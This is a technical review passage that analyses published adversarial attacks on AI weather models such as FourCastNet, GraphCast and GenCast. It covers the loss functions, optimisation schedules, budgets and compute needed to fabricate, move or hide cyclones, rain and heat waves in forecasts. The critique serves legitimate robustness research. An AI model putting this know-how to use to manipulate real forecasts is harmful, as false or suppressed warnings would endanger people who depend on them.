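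The single step can also fail outside the toy example. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, attacked networks from five fields, one of which predicts the properties of nuclear matter from a single input, its temperature. At some temperatures, random changes caused larger errors than sign-method changes of equal size. Close to the starting point, the error rose fastest in one direction, but farther out it was larger in the other direction.

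Most recent attacks on weather models use Adam, an optimiser that developers also use to train networks, instead of the plain sign of the gradient. Adam keeps a running average of each value's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A value therefore moves at nearly the full rate if its gradient keeps the same sign, and hardly moves if the sign keeps changing. Each step takes one forecast and one backward pass, whatever the update rule.

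### The sign method on FourCastNet

In their weather experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the released weights of the original FourCastNet. They started ten forecasts from different times in 2018 and changed every input value by 0.05 normalised units, which they describe as roughly 5%. In one set of runs, they used the sign method to decide whether to raise or lower each value. In another, they decided at random, so the two sets of perturbations differed only in their signs.

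The random perturbation left the forecasts close to the unperturbed ones. The sign method raised the root-mean-square error and produced structures in the wind field that appeared in neither the other forecasts nor the true state. Zhang and colleagues report the errors only in a chart, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

The comparison isolates the effect of the pattern well, but a real attacker would need unusual powers to carry out the attack. Zhang and colleagues applied a perturbation at every six-hour step, so they also altered the model's own output before feeding it back in. Someone who tampers with an analysis can change only the starting state. If the loss measured the error against the weather that later occurred, as their image example does with the true label, the attacker would also have to know the future. The results show that some small patterns damage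 FourCastNet's forecasts far more than random ones do, but because the attack was untargeted, they don't show whether an attacker could obtain a chosen forecast.

Zhang and colleagues write that in "classical algorithms", by contrast, small changes to the input usually have acceptable effects. Their experiment does not show that this contrast holds for weather, because they did not apply the same kind of perturbation to a physics-based model. Physics-based models also strongly amplify some small patterns, such as singular vectors.

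Their view of the cause also seems to have changed. In 2024 they suggested that the vulnerability is an inherent property of neural networks. The July 2026 journal version, *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), reports that the failures differ between fields and suggests that the vulnerabilities are specific to each field.

The experiment dates from December 2024, four months before Imgrund and colleagues presented their attack on GenCast as the first on AI-based weather forecasting. Calling the earlier experiment an attack does not contradict that claim if the word is used in two senses. Zhang and colleagues degraded forecasts in general, whereas Imgrund and colleagues set out to produce particular false forecasts by changing only the initial condition.

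### Steering FourCastNet toward a chosen state

In December 2025, Arif and colleagues made a targeted attack on FourCastNet with a method they call Weather Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation Optimization (WAAPO). They set the target y to the state 120 hours after the start and looked for a perturbation that would make the 24-hour forecast resemble it.

Their loss adds two penalties to the squared distance from the target:

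L(δ) = ‖F_24h(x₀ + δ) − y‖² + P_max + P_rough.

P_max penalises any variable that exceeds a maximum value at some step of the rollout, and P_rough penalises fields that vary too sharply between neighbouring grid points. Each penalty is zero up to a threshold and then grows in proportion to the excess. The thresholds for P_max come from the largest values in a five-day forecast, and those for P_rough come from the fields' average roughness over the same period.

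Both penalties act on the perturbed atmospheric states, including the initial one, and neither limits the perturbation directly, so WAAPO has no fixed perturbation budget. It restricts the attacker mainly through two masks, applied after every update. One sets the perturbation to zero in all variables outside a chosen list, and the other sets it to zero at all grid points outside a chosen area. Arif and colleagues ran Adam for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01.

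They report three versions of the attack:

- With no penalties or masks, the perturbation could alter all 20 variables everywhere. The 24-hour temperature forecast came closer to the 120-hour target than to the true temperatures at 24 hours.
- With changes allowed only to the temperature two metres above the ground, the forecast temperatures looked much the same as in the unrestricted attack. The gradients at first became so large that the search failed to settle, and Arif and colleagues had to cap their size and vary the learning rate.
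- With changes allowed only to the two-metre temperature over South America, the forecast changed within that region but did not reach the target temperatures.

The mask for South America covers the whole continent, at 200 by 300 grid points, or about 50 by 75 degrees, but the regional attack still did not fully achieve its aim. Arif and colleagues suspect that FourCastNet mixes information between distant places and so dilutes a local perturbation. They did not test this explanation, for instance by repeating the attack with larger masks or shorter lead times.

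They also compare the perturbations with the Gaussian noise of 0.3 normalised units that FourCastNet's developers used. The total length of the temperature-only perturbation was 0.565 times that of the noise, and the ratio for South America was 0.105. They conclude from this that perturbations smaller than random noise can have a disproportionate effect.

The ratio is misleading for a perturbation concentrated in one variable. If the noise covered all 20 variables, as their formula implies, the temperature-only perturbation has a root-mean-square size of 0.565 × 0.3 × √20, or about 0.76 normalised units, at the values it changes, which is two and a half times the size of the noise. The same calculation for South America gives about 0.59 normalised units, which is more than 10 K for near-surface temperature. With such large changes to today's temperatures, a changed temperature forecast for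 tomorrow is less surprising.

The evidence for targeted control is also narrow. Arif and colleagues show maps for very few cases, apparently all from a single forecast start in 2018, and give no success rate. The target was a state from the same week and hour of the day, so the attack had to reproduce a few days of ordinary weather change rather than a dangerous heat wave. Their appendix describes how an attacker might move or hide a hurricane, but all the experiments concern temperature. They list surface pressure and other models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, as future work.

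### Changing one area and leaving the rest alone

WAAPO's South American attack limits where the perturbation may act. An attacker who wants a false forecast for one city must instead change the forecast there without changing it elsewhere. FABLE (Forecast Alteration By Localized targeted advErsarial attack) measures the error both inside and outside the target area. The error inside is the summed absolute difference between the perturbed forecast and the attacker's target. The error outside is the same sum over all other places and times, where the target is the original forecast.

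FABLE minimises the distance between the whole forecast and this combined target, plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. It adjusts wavelet coefficients, which describe the input at different scales, rather than the grid values themselves. It optimises with Adam and clips every value to within 2.5 standard deviations of the original. This limit is very loose, but the average change was far smaller.

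Deng and colleagues tested the method on two models. CLCRN, a regional network, predicted daily temperature or precipitation at 1,320 points over North America. For a global test, they trained FourCastNet's architecture from scratch on ERA5 data with a grid spacing of 5.625 degrees, which gives only 2,048 points. This version takes the last 12 six-hourly values of a single variable and predicts the next 12 at once.

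The global test therefore differs in important ways from an attack on the released FourCastNet. The attacker could alter three days of past data, no rollout took place, and the network had no wind or pressure fields that could carry a disturbance around the globe. Of the two global variables tested, temperature is the informative one, because the other, incoming solar radiation at the top of the atmosphere, can be calculated from the date and the position of the sun without a weather model.

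For temperature, the attacker's target was a forecast 9 to 10 K higher or lower than the original at a chosen place and time, fading out over neighbouring hours and, in the global test, across the eight adjacent grid points. Deng and colleagues adapted several existing attacks to the same task. The table shows the average results for temperature, as summed errors in standard deviations:

| Method | North America, inside | North America, outside | Global, inside | Global, outside |
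|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.37 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 22 |
| Adam on grid values | 0.36 | 2.4 | 0.63 | 14 |
| Projected descent | 0.41 | 9.7 | 0.69 | 37 |
| Sign method, one step | 0.75 | 1,496 | 21 | 3,003 |
| Best of several random perturbations | 2.2 | 288 | 38 | 6,237 |

The iterated attacks work far better than a single step, especially outside the target area. The loss explains much of the gap. Before the attack begins, the forecast outside the target equals the original forecast, so the error there is zero and contributes nothing to the first gradient. The sign method still moves every input value by the full step, including those that barely affect the target. An iterated attack can correct the resulting errors outside the target from the second step onward.

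In the global test, dividing the errors by the number of values gives an average error outside the target of about 2.6 K after the single sign step. With Adam on the grid values, the average error was about 0.01 K outside the target and roughly 0.1 K inside it, where the forecast is compared with the attacker's chosen temperatures. For this reduced model, at least, an attacker can choose a temperature change for one place and obtain it almost exactly.

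FABLE never had the lowest error inside the target area in any of the four combinations of region and variable. It had the lowest error outside the target in three of them, but in the global temperature test, Adam applied to the grid values beat it both inside and outside. Deng and colleagues still rank FABLE first overall because they also count how closely the perturbed input resembles the original and how well it preserves correlations in space and time. FABLE's perturbations are smaller and less conspicuous, but the resulting forecast matches the attacker's target less exactly.

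Precipitation was much harder to control. In the North American test, errors inside the target ranged only from 63 to 71 across the six methods Deng and colleagues compared. FABLE's error of 69.4 was slightly worse than the best random perturbation's 69.0. FABLE changed the forecast outside the target far less, but this is of little use to an attacker who hasn't produced the false rain. Rainfall is zero or near zero at most places and times, with rare large values, and Deng and colleagues note that attacks had to make larger changes to move a forecast between ordinary and extreme amounts.

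They also varied the perturbation limit for the existing attacks on precipitation. Loosening the limit brought the forecast closer to the target inside the chosen area but increased both the errors outside it and the changes to the input.

Attacking models of this size takes little computation. For the global temperature test, 500 steps of FABLE on a batch of 30 inputs took under two minutes on a single graphics processor.

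### Moving cyclones in GraphCast

Much of the Michigan State University group behind FABLE also attacked a full global model, GraphCast. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) used a method they call Cyc-Attack to try to change the tropical cyclone tracks in its forecasts.

Cyclone tracks are difficult to target with gradient-based attacks. GraphCast outputs fields of pressure, wind and temperature, and a separate program, TempestExtremes, searches them for low pressure with a warm core, applies thresholds to the wind speed, and links the positions into tracks. These rules have no useful gradient, because a small change in pressure usually does not change whether a point counts as a cyclone.

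Deng and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate TempestExtremes and computed gradients through that network. Fewer than one grid point in 10,000 contains a cyclone at any given time, so a network trained in the ordinary way can perform badly, and theirs at first marked false cyclones all over the globe. They reduced these errors by training it to recognise a small disc around each cyclone, with the highest value at the centre.

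The attack on GraphCast's input then proceeds in three stages:

1. The program alters the forecast fields directly until the imitation tracker finds a cyclone along the attacker's chosen track.
2. It searches for a change to GraphCast's two input states that reproduces those altered fields near the original and target tracks, while leaving the rest of the forecast alone.
3. It refines that change with gradients that run from the predicted track back through the imitation tracker and GraphCast to the input.

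The paper also reports the first stage separately, as an attack on its own. This attack requires an attacker who can edit a forecast after GraphCast has produced it, so the evidence about GraphCast's sensitivity to the initial condition comes from the results for all three stages together, not from the first stage alone.

Deng and colleagues tested ten major cyclones, including Haiyan in 2013 and Maria in 2017. Each forecast ran for 38 six-hour steps, or nine and a half days, on a one-degree grid. They allowed each value in the pressure, wind, temperature and geopotential fields to change by up to three standard deviations. They counted a target track as found if at least half its positions lay within two degrees of the closest predicted track.

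By that standard, Cyc-Attack produced 65% of the target tracks, while an Adam attack without the first two stages produced 4%. The gap suggests that the loss guides the search poorly at the start, when the forecast has no cyclone near the target, and that an intermediate goal made of complete weather fields helps. However, the success criterion is lenient. When Deng and colleagues compared individual positions instead of whole tracks, the attack missed 62% of the target positions. They give no uncertainty range for the attacks on the input, and ten cyclones are too few for a precise success rate.

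Distance had a strong effect. For Hurricane Zeta of 2020, they tried to remove the predicted track altogether and then to move it by different amounts:

| Goal for Hurricane Zeta | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the track | The predicted cyclone disappeared |
| Move it by 755 km on average | The original track disappeared, but no cyclone formed near the target |
| Move it by 480 km | The cyclone followed the first part of the target track, then departed from it |
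| Move it by 240 km | Success by the track criterion |
| Move it by 180 km | Success by the track criterion, with a closer match |

Hiding a storm was easier than sending it somewhere far away, at least in this case. This is plausible because many different forecasts contain no cyclone on the original track, whereas a distant target requires a cyclone at particular places on particular days. Deng and colleagues suggest that the attacks on distant targets may have failed because the perturbation budget was too small, or because no change to two input states could give enough control over 38 later ones. They did not repeat these attacks with a larger budget, which would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

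Each attack took about nine minutes on one high-end graphics processor and used 38 gigabytes of its memory. For someone who has GraphCast's published weights, neither the hardware nor the time is a serious obstacle.

Froelich and Engelke (2026) independently reached a similar result at a finer resolution. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, they attacked the operational version of GraphCast on its quarter-degree grid, aiming to generate realistic, intense cyclones for research. Standard attacks controlled the cyclones' tracks effectively, but the forecasts lacked realistic gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential and were even blurrier than GraphCast's usual output. The same happened with a version of GraphCast that other researchers had fine-tuned to represent small-scale features better. The conference abstract supports the finding that tracks can be controlled,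 but it gives no success rates or perturbation sizes, so it doesn't show how small a change is enough.

The blurring limits an attacker's ability to create a false forecast of extreme wind more than a false track forecast. A track forecast depends mostly on the position of the storm's centre, which a blurred field can still show. A forecast of extreme wind needs a steep pressure gradient around the centre, which GraphCast already has difficulty producing at high resolution.

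### Pangu-Weather and AIFS

Nobody appears to have published a gradient-based attack on Pangu-Weather or ECMWF's AIFS. Studies of these models have so far tested their sensitivity in other ways. *How Initial Perturbations Affect AI-Driven Tropical Cyclone Predictions?* (Zhu and An, 2026) examines how Pangu-Weather's cyclone forecasts respond to changes in the initial condition. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) compares how six models respond to random noise as large as one standard deviation. Aurora and SFNO removed much of the noise and returned to realistic fields. Pangu-Weather also reduced the noise but settled into unrealistic fields, and the forecasts of AIFS and GraphCast were severely disturbed.

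This test, like others that use random noise, does not show which models are more resistant to an attack. The missing attack experiment is feasible for AIFS because its weights are public.

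## Attacks on diffusion-based ensemble forecasts

GenCast gives a different forecast every time it runs, even from the same initial condition. An attacker therefore needs one perturbation that shifts most of the forecasts GenCast might produce, or at least enough of them to change users' decisions. Imgrund and colleagues released an attack of this kind in April 2025 and published it that October at ACM CCS, a computer security conference.

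### How GenCast draws a 12-hour step

GenCast is a diffusion model, a network that, like many image generators, generates data by removing noise in stages. For nearly all variables, it generates the change over the next 12 hours and adds it to the current state. GenCast scales these changes so that a typical 12-hour change in each variable equals 1.

A forecast step begins with a global field of random noise, which contains no information about the weather and is about 80 times as large as the typical change in the atmosphere over one step. A network called the denoiser takes this field, the two latest atmospheric states and the current noise level, and estimates the change without the noise. The program uses this estimate to move to a lower noise level, then calls the denoiser again. The noise is about 4.5 times the typical change halfway through and 3% of it near the end, and the last stage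 removes the rest.

Price and colleagues used 20 stages, with two calls to the denoiser in each except the last, which needs only one. Each 12-hour step therefore takes 39 calls, roughly the 40 steps that Imgrund and colleagues mention. The program also adds fresh noise along the way.

If ηₖ stands for all the random numbers in step k, the forecast proceeds as

xₖ₊₁ = G(xₖ, xₖ₋₁, ηₖ).

New random numbers give a new ensemble member. With the random numbers fixed, G is an ordinary deterministic function, which an attacker can differentiate.

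### Why the gradient is costly and random

A two-day forecast takes four steps, or 156 sequential calls to the denoiser, and computing the exact gradient requires backpropagating through all of them. Memory is already a constraint for GraphCast, which has no such chain within a step. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error* uses GraphCast's one-degree version, citing the memory that gradients through long forecasts require.

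The gradient in that 2026 paper had to go back through one network pass per six-hour step, whereas GenCast needs 39 passes per 12-hour step. Price and colleagues did not have to differentiate through this chain of passes to train GenCast. They added noise of random strength to a real 12-hour change in the weather and trained the denoiser to recover the change in a single pass. Imgrund and colleagues consider the exact gradient too demanding to compute. A search with 50 updates would take 7,800 forward passes and as many backward.

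The gradient also depends on the random numbers. Let L(δ, η) be the target loss for the member that the random numbers η produce. An attacker who wants to affect the whole ensemble has to lower the average of L over η, and can estimate the gradient of that average from K members:

∇E[L(δ, η)] ≈ (1/K) Σₘ ∇L(δ, ηₘ).

Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, used this approach against networks that forecast share prices and electricity consumption. It worked better than an alternative that relies on the probability density of the output. GenCast supplies only samples, not a density.

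One ensemble member may not be enough to estimate the gradient an attacker needs. Suppose an input change δ raises the forecast wind by 0.5δ on average, but each member responds by either +2.5δ or −1.5δ, with equal probability. The gradient from a single member then has the wrong sign half the time. Averaging over K members gives a standard error of 2/√K, so the attacker needs 16 members to reduce the error to 0.5, the size of the average gradient.

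### Two noise levels per step

Earlier attacks on diffusion models used a single noise level per update. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvDM, which alters paintings slightly to stop image generators from imitating their style. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) introduced DP-Attacker, which targets networks that generate a robot's movements from camera images. It adds noise to a movement the attacker wants and changes the image to steer the denoiser toward that movement. Each update calls the denoiser once, at a randomly chosen noise level.

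Imgrund and colleagues instead approximate each 12-hour step with two calls:

1. The program draws one noise level from the upper half of GenCast's schedule and one from the lower half.
2. It fills a global field with random noise at the higher level.
3. It calls the denoiser to bring the field down to the lower level.
4. It calls the denoiser again to remove the remaining noise.
5. It uses the result as the latest atmospheric state and repeats the procedure for the next 12 hours.

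A two-day forecast then takes eight calls instead of 156, few enough to differentiate through.

Imgrund and colleagues attribute the weakness of a single noise level to how much the denoiser can change the forecast, which ranges from slightly at low noise to a great deal at high noise. The gradient therefore varies widely from one update to the next. The way Price and colleagues trained the denoiser suggests a further reason. Its best estimate is the average of all the clean changes compatible with the noisy field, so a single call at high noise gives a blurred result, while one at low noise treats the field as nearly finished. With two calls, the denoiser can set the broad pattern first and then add detail, as it does in a real forecast.

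The search starts from a zero perturbation and makes 50 updates, each with new noise levels and new random numbers. Momentum, a running average of the gradients, smooths out some of the randomness. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and falls almost to zero along a cosine curve. After each update, the program projects the perturbation of every variable v back into the budget:

δᵥ ← (δᵥ − μᵥ) · min(ε, σᵥ) / σᵥ.

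Here μᵥ and σᵥ are the mean and standard deviation of the perturbation over all grid points, and ε is the budget. The projection gives the perturbation a mean of zero and limits its overall size, but does not separately limit its size at each grid point.

The attacker chooses the place and the variable through the loss. In one example, R is a box around London, u and v are the two components of the wind, and the loss is

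L = −min over R of √(u² + v²).

Lowering this loss raises the weakest wind in the box, so the attack cannot succeed by creating a gale at one grid point and leaving the others calm.

### Fabricating extreme weather

For the main experiment, Imgrund and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a time in 2022 for each, after GenCast's training data ended in 2018. At every site, they tried to raise the forecast wind speed, temperature and 12-hour precipitation in separate attacks. They perturbed the two ERA5 input states two days before the target time, ran the one-degree version of GenCast and took the median of five ensemble members.

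The budget is expressed as a 0.02% to 0.25% increase in the total noise of the analysis. The perturbation itself is larger than these percentages suggest, because they measure its effect on the total noise rather than its own size.

Their thresholds for extreme weather are stricter than their summary implies. They describe an extreme as a value in the top 1% of measurements at a location, which would occur several times a year. But they calculate the threshold from the largest departure from normal in each year, taking the 99th percentile of those yearly maxima, a level that a location would exceed about once a century. They then average this level over the globe to get one threshold per variable. A temperature departure that is fairly ordinary in a continental winter can be unheard of near the equator, so the same threshold is not equally extreme at every site.

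On average, the attack reached the thresholds for wind and temperature at a noise increase of about 0.08%, and for precipitation at less than 0.05%. At 0.25%, it raised the wind speed by 30.7 m/s, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the 12-hour precipitation by 221 mm.

Imgrund and colleagues call the wind figure a 12-hour average and compare it with the peak winds of a category 1 hurricane. But in GenCast's data, only precipitation accumulates over 12 hours, and each wind value is for a single moment. The comparison therefore makes the false wind sound more sustained than it is.

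The largest shifts are also less useful to an attacker than more plausible ones. An extra 24.6 °C would turn a forecast of 30 °C into one of almost 55 °C, which any forecaster would question. The budgets needed to reach the thresholds are more informative, though they too are based on averages over the sites. Imgrund and colleagues do not report the share of sites at which each attack succeeded or compare the attack with random perturbations of the same size.

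### What the second noise level contributes

Imgrund and colleagues ran AdvDM and DP-Attacker with the same budgets. Neither reached the thresholds for wind or precipitation, and only DP-Attacker reached the temperature threshold. The gap between these attacks and the new one widened as the budget grew.

DP-Attacker is effective in its original setting. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot arm handling a can succeeded in 92% of trials with clean images and 88% with random noise, but in none with targeted perturbations. The attacker could alter every new camera image, however, whereas an attack on a forecast can change only the initial condition, and its effect must persist through several steps of the rollout.

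A further test separated the two-level approximation from the improvements to the search, momentum and the falling step size. It covered 200 of the 1,500 combinations of site, variable and budget. The table shows the average shift as a percentage of what the full attack achieved:

| Version of the attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
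| Two noise levels, simpler search | 89.3 | 93.1 | 54.4 |
| One noise level, improved search | 59.3 | 71.6 | 33.9 |
| One noise level, simpler search | 56.0 | 62.9 | 18.4 |

For wind and temperature, most of the gain comes from the second noise level. The improved search adds 3 percentage points to the wind result when the gradient comes from one noise level and 11 when it comes from two. A better search helps little when the gradient is a poor guide to the real forecast. For precipitation, both changes have a large effect. Imgrund and colleagues report no results for three or more levels, so a closer approximation might still improve the attack.

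Sites farther from the equator needed a larger noise increase on average, though it stayed below 0.25% even there. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that the cause is the grid, whose points crowd together toward the poles. The linear approximation supports this. At 60 degrees latitude, a one-degree cell covers half the area of one at the equator. A sensitive region of the same physical size therefore contains twice as many values, each with about half the effect on the forecast. The length of the gradient, √(Σ gᵢ²), is then smaller by a factor of √2, and so is the effect of an aligned perturbation of a given size.

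Another possible explanation is that warm air holds more moisture, which should make the global threshold for rain easier to reach in the tropics. The published trend combines all three variables, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

### Hiding storms and heat

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to remove three real events from the forecast by increasing the noise by up to 0.25% two and a half days before each event peaked. GenCast had predicted all three correctly without the attack.

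Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. The attack minimised forecast precipitation across the region where the storm was due, and the rain there disappeared from the forecast. In the intermediate forecast steps, the storm released its rain over the ocean and weakened before it reached land. A forecaster who looked at these steps would have seen a believable reason for the missing rain.

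For the European heat wave of 2006, the attack lowered forecast temperatures in the eastern part of the affected area. It also removed the extreme heat from neighbouring areas and lowered the forecast around the North Sea to between 5 and 10 °C. Such cold during a heat wave would probably arouse suspicion. The loss rewarded ever lower temperatures, and Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid this by setting a target temperature instead.

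The attack on the forecast of Hurricane Katrina (2005) reduced the wind at the original landfall site near New Orleans and raised it at another site. The storm's centre, located by the lowest sea-level pressure, moved toward the new site. The attack's loss included only wind speed, so GenCast had adjusted the pressure field along with the wind.

These cases show that the attack can weaken or move an event as well as invent one, but three hand-picked events are not enough to estimate its success rate. Price and colleagues trained GenCast on years that include Katrina and the heat wave but not Amphan. Nobody has tested whether an event is easier or harder to hide when it falls within the training years.

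### What five members can show

The median of five members exceeds a threshold when at least three of them do. Averaged over 100 sites, this median is a reasonable measure of how far an attack shifts the forecast, because chance differences between small ensembles largely cancel. But at a single site, it is a poor indicator of the probability that a full ensemble would give for a false event.

Suppose a fraction p of a very large ensemble would predict the event. The chance that all five members predict it is p⁵, so a unanimous result shows only that p is above about 55%, at 95% confidence. If none of the five predicts it, p could still be as high as 45%.

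This uncertainty matters because many users act on low probabilities, such as the 5% in the heat-wave example. Price and colleagues also consider a cyclone for which the loss is 100 times the cost of preparing, which lowers the threshold for acting to 1%. Each member of a 50-member ensemble contributes 2%, so a single member that predicts the cyclone is enough to exceed that threshold.

An attack can cause a false alarm for users who act on probabilities below 50% without pushing the ensemble median past the threshold, because the median passes it only when about half the members do. The perturbation needed might therefore be smaller than the published averages suggest. A user who acts only on probabilities of 80% or more would be harder to mislead in this way.

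The median is too weak a test of whether an attack has hidden an event. Two of the five members could still predict the storm without changing the median, and a full ensemble with the same proportion would give the storm a 40% probability, far above the level at which people should prepare. To show with 95% confidence that the probability had fallen below 5%, Imgrund and colleagues would have needed 59 members, none of them predicting the event. The concealment cases therefore show that the typical forecast changed, but not that a warning based on the full ensemble would have failed.

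An attacker could try to control the forecast probability directly. The number of members beyond a threshold has no useful gradient, just as the rules of TempestExtremes have none, but the attacker could replace it with a smooth function that rises steeply near the threshold. To hide a storm, the attacker could give extra weight in the loss to the members with the most rain. The GenCast attack instead uses the forecast value from one random draw at a time, which pushes the average down and gives the most extreme members no extra weight.

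Ensemble spread would also affect what users believe. The false forecast will look certain if the perturbation moves all the members together, but if it moves some much further than others, the larger spread may serve as a warning. Imgrund and colleagues do not report the spread. In their test, the members also differ only through GenCast's own randomness, whereas Price and colleagues started each member from a slightly different initial condition. An attack on such an ensemble would need a perturbation that works from all those initial conditions.

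### What the attacker would need

Imgrund and colleagues note that their attacker needs the model's weights. Without them, a search by trial and error would be impractical, because a weather service runs its model on new data only once per cycle. At one query every 12 hours, 1,000 queries would take 500 days. An attacker could instead train a copy on the published forecasts and attack the copy, but collecting enough forecasts would also be slow.

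The attacker also has to prepare the perturbation before the analysis exists. Imgrund and colleagues propose computing it from a forecast of the two input states. Their algorithm takes the actual states as input, so the published results do not show how much of the effect would remain if that forecast contained errors.

The experiment covers a single forecast cycle. In practice, a new forecast would soon replace the manipulated one, so an attacker would have to keep up the deception until people had acted on it. Imgrund and colleagues point out that repeated cycles might also help the attacker, because each analysis builds on a short forecast from the previous analysis and could carry earlier tampering forward. The attacker could then spread smaller changes over several days. But each cycle would also bring in untampered observations that could correct the state, and only an experiment with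 a full assimilation system could show which effect is stronger.

The perturbation is added after assimilation, and the forecast is not statistically corrected. Imgrund and colleagues expect correction to make little difference because it would start from a manipulated forecast, but they did not test this.

### Later work on probabilistic models

Only one later study appears to have used gradients to perturb a probabilistic global model. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) looked for changes to the atmosphere that might one day prevent extreme rain, and used the attack by Imgrund and colleagues as a comparison. They applied it to 219 cases of extreme rain over land in 2022 that GenCast had predicted.

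The task was easier because the rain was only 12 hours away, a single GenCast step, but harder because the perturbation could alter only temperature and wind, and only in the later of the two input states. With a budget of 0.07 normalised units, the value in the original implementation, the attack removed on average 95% of the forecast rain in the target areas. Every grid point that had exceeded the threshold for extreme rain fell below it. Each attack took about 14 seconds.

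These results extend the evidence on hidden events from three chosen cases to all the extremes in one year that met the study's criteria. However, they show changes in the forecast amount of rain, not in the probability of extreme rain in a full ensemble.

Ueyama and colleagues also developed a gentler method. While GenCast draws the state from which the next step will start, the method nudges each denoised estimate toward less rain later. The perturbation is the difference between this guided state and the one GenCast would otherwise have drawn. At the strongest setting, the method removed 85% of the rain with smaller changes to the atmosphere than the original attack, and the error in the rain forecast outside the target area was less than a quarter as large. Ueyama and colleagues did not intend the method as an attack, but someone who wanted to hide a storm without disturbing the rest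 of the forecast could use the same idea.

Nobody seems to have published an attack on the newer ensemble models, most of which would be easier to differentiate through than GenCast. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* describes how several of them produce their ensemble members.

According to that 2026 paper, the ensemble version of ECMWF's AIFS adds new random noise inside the network for each ensemble member and time step. If the noise is held fixed, the software can compute the gradient of this model, or of FourCastNet 3, in much the same way as for a deterministic model.

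Google DeepMind's FGN takes a similar approach. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* as a more accurate successor to GenCast. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) explains that FGN turns 32 random numbers into small changes throughout the network. Its ensemble combines four separately trained networks, so a single perturbation would have to work on all four to shift every member's forecast.

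Attacking GenCast may also come to require less computation. Yang, Briant and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles*, trained a second network to reproduce GenCast's one-degree forecasts with one call per 12-hour step instead of 39. In tests on 12 start dates in 2022, the faster network matched GenCast on the main measures of accuracy and largely preserved its ensemble spread. An attacker could compute an exact gradient through the faster network far more easily than through GenCast, but nobody has tested whether the resulting perturbation would also work on GenCast.

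## How small the perturbations are

Researchers describe nearly all of these perturbations as small, but they measure size variously as a fraction of a standard deviation, by comparison with random noise, or, for the GenCast attack, as a percentage increase in the noise of the analysis. In kelvins, the largest perturbation is more than 200 times the smallest. The smallest is far below the usual error of an analysis, and the largest is more than ten times that error.

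### From normalised units to kelvins

One normalised unit is one standard deviation over all places and seasons. In ERA5, that is roughly 21 K for the temperature two metres above the ground, 5 m/s for one component of the near-surface wind and 340 m for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface.

The standard deviations of temperature and height are large mainly because the tropics differ so much from the poles. The standard deviation of a wind component depends much less on that contrast, so a perturbation of the same number of normalised units disturbs temperature or height more seriously than wind.

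Analysis error also varies, and it is smaller over Europe than over the Southern Ocean. The rough comparison here assumes typical errors of 1 K for two-metre temperature, 1 m/s for a wind component and 5 m for the 500 hPa height, in both the analysis and the 12-hour forecast it starts from. These are round values, not measurements.

Zhang and colleagues changed every input of FourCastNet by 0.05 normalised units. This is about 1 K for temperature (one typical analysis error), 0.25 m/s for wind (a quarter of one) and 17 m for height (more than three). They describe the change as roughly 5%, which is true of the standard deviation but not of the value itself, since 1 K is only about 0.3% of a typical surface temperature of 288 K. A 1 K change is hard to notice among the daily swings of a Siberian winter, but over a tropical ocean it can exceed the usual difference between one day and the next.

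A new perturbation was also applied at every six-hour step. A five-day forecast has 20 steps, so if the perturbation at a grid point kept the same sign throughout, the changes there would add up to 20 K. This is an upper limit, but 0.05 still understates the total interference.

Arif and colleagues used much larger perturbations on the same model. The sizes calculated earlier correspond to typical changes to the current temperature of 16 K for the temperature-only attack (0.76 normalised units) and 12 K for South America (0.59 units).

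Those sizes are based on the assumption that the random noise used for comparison covered all 20 variables, as the paper's formula implies. Even if the noise covered only two-metre temperature, the perturbations would be about 3.6 K over the globe and 2.8 K over South America, still well above a typical analysis error.

### What a 0.25% increase in noise means

The budget of the GenCast attack is harder to convert. Imgrund and colleagues define the budget ε as the standard deviation of the perturbation, calculated for each variable over all 65,160 grid points. They limit the "increase in noise" to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, σ_b, and in one place write the limit as ε ≤ 0.25%. Taken literally, this means ε is at most 0.0025 σ_b.

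Independent errors, however, add up as variances. Imgrund and colleagues use this rule themselves when they model the perturbed analysis, giving it a total error variance of σ_b² + ε². If the total standard deviation rises by 0.25%, then

√(σ_b² + ε²) = 1.0025 σ_b, and so ε = √(1.0025² − 1) σ_b ≈ 0.071 σ_b.

This perturbation is 28 times as large as the literal one. The gap is even wider for the smaller budgets:

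| Increase in noise | ε if the percentage is the perturbation's own size | ε if total noise rises by the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (smallest budget) | 0.0002 σ_b | 0.020 σ_b |
| 0.05% (more than enough for extreme rain) | 0.0005 σ_b | 0.032 σ_b |
| 0.08% (enough for extreme wind or heat) | 0.0008 σ_b | 0.040 σ_b |
| 0.25% (full budget) | 0.0025 σ_b | 0.071 σ_b |

The evidence strongly favours the right-hand column. Ueyama and colleagues reran the attack with ε set to 0.07 "in normalized units, following the original implementation", which matches 0.071 if the unit is the standard deviation of the background error.

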